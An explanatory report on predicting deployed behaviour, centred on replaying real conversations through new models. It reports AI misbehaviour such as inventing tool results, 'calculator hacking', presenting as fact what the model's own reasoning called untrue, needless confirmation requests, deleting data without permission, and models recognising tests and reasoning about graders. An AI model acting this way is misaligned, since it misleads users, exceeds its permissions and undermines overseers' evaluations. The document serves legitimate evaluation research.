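During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tried to detect infection from coughs, breathing or speech. Of the 93 papers on the idea by July 2022, 44 reported scores above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 67,842 people in England with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Participants recorded coughs, sharp breaths and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", and the recordings of the sentence gave the best results.

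The model's AUC was 0.846 on a random sample of participants kept out of training. The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and answers to six symptom questions. On this set, the model's AUC was 0.619.

The drop came from how the study recruited people. Most of those recruited through the national testing service had taken a test because they felt ill. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 among participants, but would have been about 0.15 in a random sample of the public with 2% infected. A model could therefore do well by detecting signs of illness, or even age and gender, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19. Testing on a random sample of participants could not reveal this shortcut because the sample contained the same shortcut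 as the training data.

Coppock and colleagues also built a test set with roughly the public's mix of ages, genders and symptoms. The AUC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for a short questionnaire about symptoms and personal details, and 0.787 for both together. For public screening, 0.733 is a better forecast than the balanced set's 0.619, because infected people in the real population have more symptoms. The balanced set is deliberately unrealistic so that it can be used to measure how well the model does without relying on symptoms, which people could simply report.

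Knowing this helps predict when the model will get worse. In a season with many colds, more uninfected people cough, so a model that depends on symptoms will raise more false alarms. Even the remaining 0.619 may not come entirely from the disease, since the researchers found signs of other, unmeasured differences between the groups.

They also recommend judging such a test by its benefit, which depends on how rare the infection is. Suppose 2% of 1,000 people are infected, and the test correctly classifies 70% of the infected and 70% of the uninfected. It sends 14 infected and 294 uninfected people into isolation. If each isolated infected person would otherwise have infected one other person, the test prevents 14 infections. If isolating someone does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the net benefit is about 8 infections prevented, but if the harm equals 0.2 infections, the testing does more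 harm than good.

One objection to balancing is that COVID-19 causes symptoms, so symptoms are legitimate evidence of infection. *SympCoughNet*, a 2025 model that uses reported symptoms as well as audio, therefore controls for symptoms only in testing. Its AUC was about 0.94 for men and 0.95 for women, but 0.79 among people with a new continuous cough, the group doctors would most want help diagnosing.

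Fake-speech collections may contain similar shortcuts. In *ML-ITW*, 86% of the clips from Douyin, a Chinese video platform, are fake, compared with 8% of those from YouTube. A detector trained on part of that collection could score well on the rest by recognising each platform's audio compression. Testing it on equal numbers of real and fake clips from each platform would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

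## Replaying real conversations through a new model before release

The most direct check of pre-release forecasts against later traffic comes from text chat and concerns how often a chatbot misbehaves, rather than speech recognition errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations through the company's newer models and compared each model's rate of misbehaviour in the replay with its rate among real users. A bus line that stores its calls could try something similar.

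### How the replay works

1. Draw a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix the list of kinds and the grading instructions for each.
5. Grade the replies. The share that shows a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate.
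6. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way.

Suppose a user asked for a recipe, got one, and then asked how many calories it contained. The new model receives the request, the old model's recipe and the calorie question, and writes only the answer to that question. Replaying is much like a silent run, but it uses stored traffic, so the developer can repeat it for every candidate model.

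The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and some other categories, so the forecasts apply best to the traffic that remained.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the result of a web search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply before and after release, so the forecasts predict the rate of misbehaviour this grader detects. If it missed half of all cases both times, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly, though both would be half the true rate.

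### Correct forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The other was based on OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. It covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

Replay was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay got the direction right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right in 84% of cases with changes that large.

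Replay's 92% and the hard prompts' 54% are 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. The 13 cases also include only large changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

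Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. Some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change since GPT-5.2. The median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

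### Failed forecasts

For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). The table gives some of replay's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
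| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning said was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall to about a sixth of its old level. It tripled instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

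The overall comparison used a score that penalises each forecast by how surprising it makes the real result:

penalty = −[k × ln(p) + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and k is the real rate. An error on a common misbehaviour is penalised more than the same proportional error on a rare one. Replay's biggest gain over the no-change forecast, on tool results, was almost equal to its biggest loss, on untrue facts. Calculator hacking helped make replay's average slightly worse than the no-change forecast's.

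Replay gave a closer forecast than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when the real rate barely changes. This is plausible, but the 8 out of 11 is less impressive than it looks, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for those 11.

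In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues warn that their experiments could not measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. They also ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour in the replayed conversations, and report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

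### What "outcome-blinded" covered

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts outcome-blinded, which is a weaker claim than saying they made them before release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then improved the replay and registered a second set on 20 April, after the two weeks of traffic used to test the forecasts had ended. They report that nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

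After looking, they found two mistakes in the simpler forecasts they were comparing replay with. Correcting them made replay look worse both times, and to their credit they published all three versions:

| Version | p against assuming no change | p against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

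The forecasts made entirely before release therefore did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with hard prompts should not count as confirmation, even though p is below 0.05. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which make up 40 of the 60 pairs behind the correlation of 0.91, were retrospective.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users write different things after the release, or because it doesn't copy the production system exactly. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4:

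forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

Both replayed rates come from GPT-5.4. The first bracket measures the change in what users wrote, and the second measures the effect of the imperfect copy. The two can partly cancel, for example when one is 0.5 and the other is 1.5.

The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the copy must account for at least an eightfold error there. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they produced the replies with different software from the one that served real users, which they have since fixed. Rates also drifted from week to week under the same model, so they now think it may be better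 to sample only the most recent conversations.

#### Older public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between them.

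In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the rest. This is roughly what one would expect from the WildChat data, since about two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, this ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, a test that uses only artificial conversations. This agreement doesn't establish that either test predicts behaviour in use. They suggest that both tests may mostly measure the same ordinary faults, such as inventing facts.

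### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that real conversations don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. OpenAI reports in a research post that such awareness has already affected the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of ordinary tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

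A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from the ordinary tests. The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

A plain speech recogniser doesn't reason about whether it is being tested, so the developer of the bus phone line needn't worry about this. A voice agent built on a language model might well notice that every test caller has the same synthetic voice and a tidy request.

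#### Convincing tools and accurate rates

Replay is harder when the model can act, for example by editing files or running programs. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and had another language model make up the tools' responses instead.

The researchers then showed a judge, also a language model, the real ending of a task and a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the task, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

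This measures realism and doesn't itself show that the rates are accurate. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, mostly after a tool fails unexpectedly. Because most tasks involve no such failure, a simulator whose tools never failed could still fool the judge in nearly every comparison, but its forecast would be far too low. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

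Replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4 itself provides better evidence. The rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, which supports the accuracy of the simulated tools. But a new model may call different tools in a different order, so it might not behave the same way in the simulation as in use.

### Later uses

OpenAI has since used replay for several releases. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the replay had changed too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only one of these releases with a full published check on ChatGPT traffic.

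The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare one replay with another rather than with real rates, which removes any bias that affects both models equally. In the earlier study, for example, replay gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The replay rates were 33% and 42% too low, but the forecast of little change was roughly right. The developer of a speech recogniser could likewise run replays on both the old and new releases to forecast the difference.

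Replay now also reproduces real use more closely. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. OpenAI also used replay to predict that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would become more common when its staff coded with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported an increase of similar size once staff were using the model, but published no figures for comparison.

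OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge took the replayed ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, but Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself. But a replay that looks real to a judge may still lead the model to reason about being tested. Even excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

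Such thoughts don't always come from a flaw in the replay. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that tool errors and files that change unexpectedly can trigger them, and that both also occur in real use.

Old conversations are also a poor test of a model that can do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Replaying one reply at a time seems unlikely to reveal failures that build up over a long task.

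### The argument against testing models alone

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model can't establish how a deployed system will behave. They write the system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who uses and supervises it. Two hypothetical medical services use the same model. One passes each question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two services behave differently, and no test of the model alone could reveal the difference.

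A fixed correction for S won't solve this, because the effect of S varies by model. In 180 transcripts from three models, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that adding an instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

Williams and colleagues' results support part of this argument. The same model, given the same conversations, had a calculator hacking rate at least eight times lower in the replay than in production, and only the surrounding system differed. However, their method tests more than the model, because it tries to keep S the same and takes much of C from real traffic. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the inference can work if both are fixed.

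Their argument also counts more against certainty than against useful prediction. If a service keeps the same S and C, a test could rank models correctly for that service without measuring either. How often this happens has to be measured, and can't be learned from two imagined medical services. WildChat's 63.9% suggests that even a test with the wrong C has some predictive value, though not much.

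Replay also doesn't yet cover the whole system. The GPT-5.5 forecasts left out the safeguards that work alongside the model, so OpenAI expected actual rates of disallowed content to be lower than forecast. The equivalent mistake for the bus line would be to test the recogniser without the software that detects speech and prompts callers to repeat themselves.

### What an audio version would need

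Williams and colleagues replayed only text, and the GPT-5.6 forecasts excluded conversations that involved more than text. The bus line's developer would have to solve several problems that don't arise in written chat.

To replay calls through a new recogniser, a telephone service has to save the audio of each whole call, recorded before any noise suppression or speech detection that a later release might change. A chat log contains exactly what the user typed, but a telephone log may contain only the old recogniser's transcript. If that transcript has "report" where the caller said "airport", no new recogniser can recover the word from it. The service needs far fewer conversations than OpenAI did, because recognition errors are common. About a thousand callers can give a useful estimate of word error rate, whereas measuring a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies takes hundreds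 of thousands of conversations.

**Consent.** Software can remove names from a typed message and leave most of it intact, but a voice alone can identify the caller. Disguising the voice would change the speech the developer wants to test. Callers would therefore have to agree to let the line keep their voices and reuse them for future releases, and the forecast would cover only those who agreed. Other passengers may also be audible, and nobody has asked for their consent. Removing personal details can distort the results even in text. OpenAI suspects that this made some of GPT-5.5's replies look as though they contained invented facts.

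During a call, sound arrives in small packets, some of them late or missing, and the system has to decide whether the caller has finished before the next audio arrives. A test that supplies the whole recording at once gives the recogniser information it wouldn't have in service. The replay should send the packets at their original times, through the same software as a live call. A thousand two-minute calls last 33 hours, but replaying 20 at a time takes under two hours.

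If the caller was using a loudspeaker, the recording may contain the old system's voice, picked up by the caller's microphone. Live software removes this echo by comparing the incoming sound with the audio the system is playing. To remove it in a replay, the software would need the old system's side of the call, with exactly the same timing as in the original call.

OpenAI's check of its own replay setup is worth adopting. Before testing a new release, the developer can replay recent calls through the current release and compare the output with what that release produced live. This needs no human transcripts. If the two outputs differ by more than the recogniser normally varies between runs, the developer should fix the replay setup before trusting its forecasts.

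A recorded caller can't respond to the new system. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns of a text chat didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. That may not hold for speech, because misheard callers often change how they speak when they repeat an answer.

Suppose the old recogniser misunderstands 20 of 100 first answers, so the recordings also contain 20 repeats. The new one misunderstands 10% of first answers and 30% of repeats. Replaying all 120 recordings gives 10 + 6 errors, or 13.3%. In service, the new recogniser would cause only 10 repeats and make 10 + 3 errors in 110 answers, or 11.8%. The replay overstates the new recogniser's error rate because it includes repeats that followed mistakes the new recogniser wouldn't have made.

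The developer can avoid this by forecasting first answers and repeats separately, using the forecast for first answers to estimate how many repeats to expect. First answers are the most reliable part of the forecast, as long as the opening question stays the same. Task completion depends on everything the caller does after the first answer, so the developer still has to measure it on live calls.
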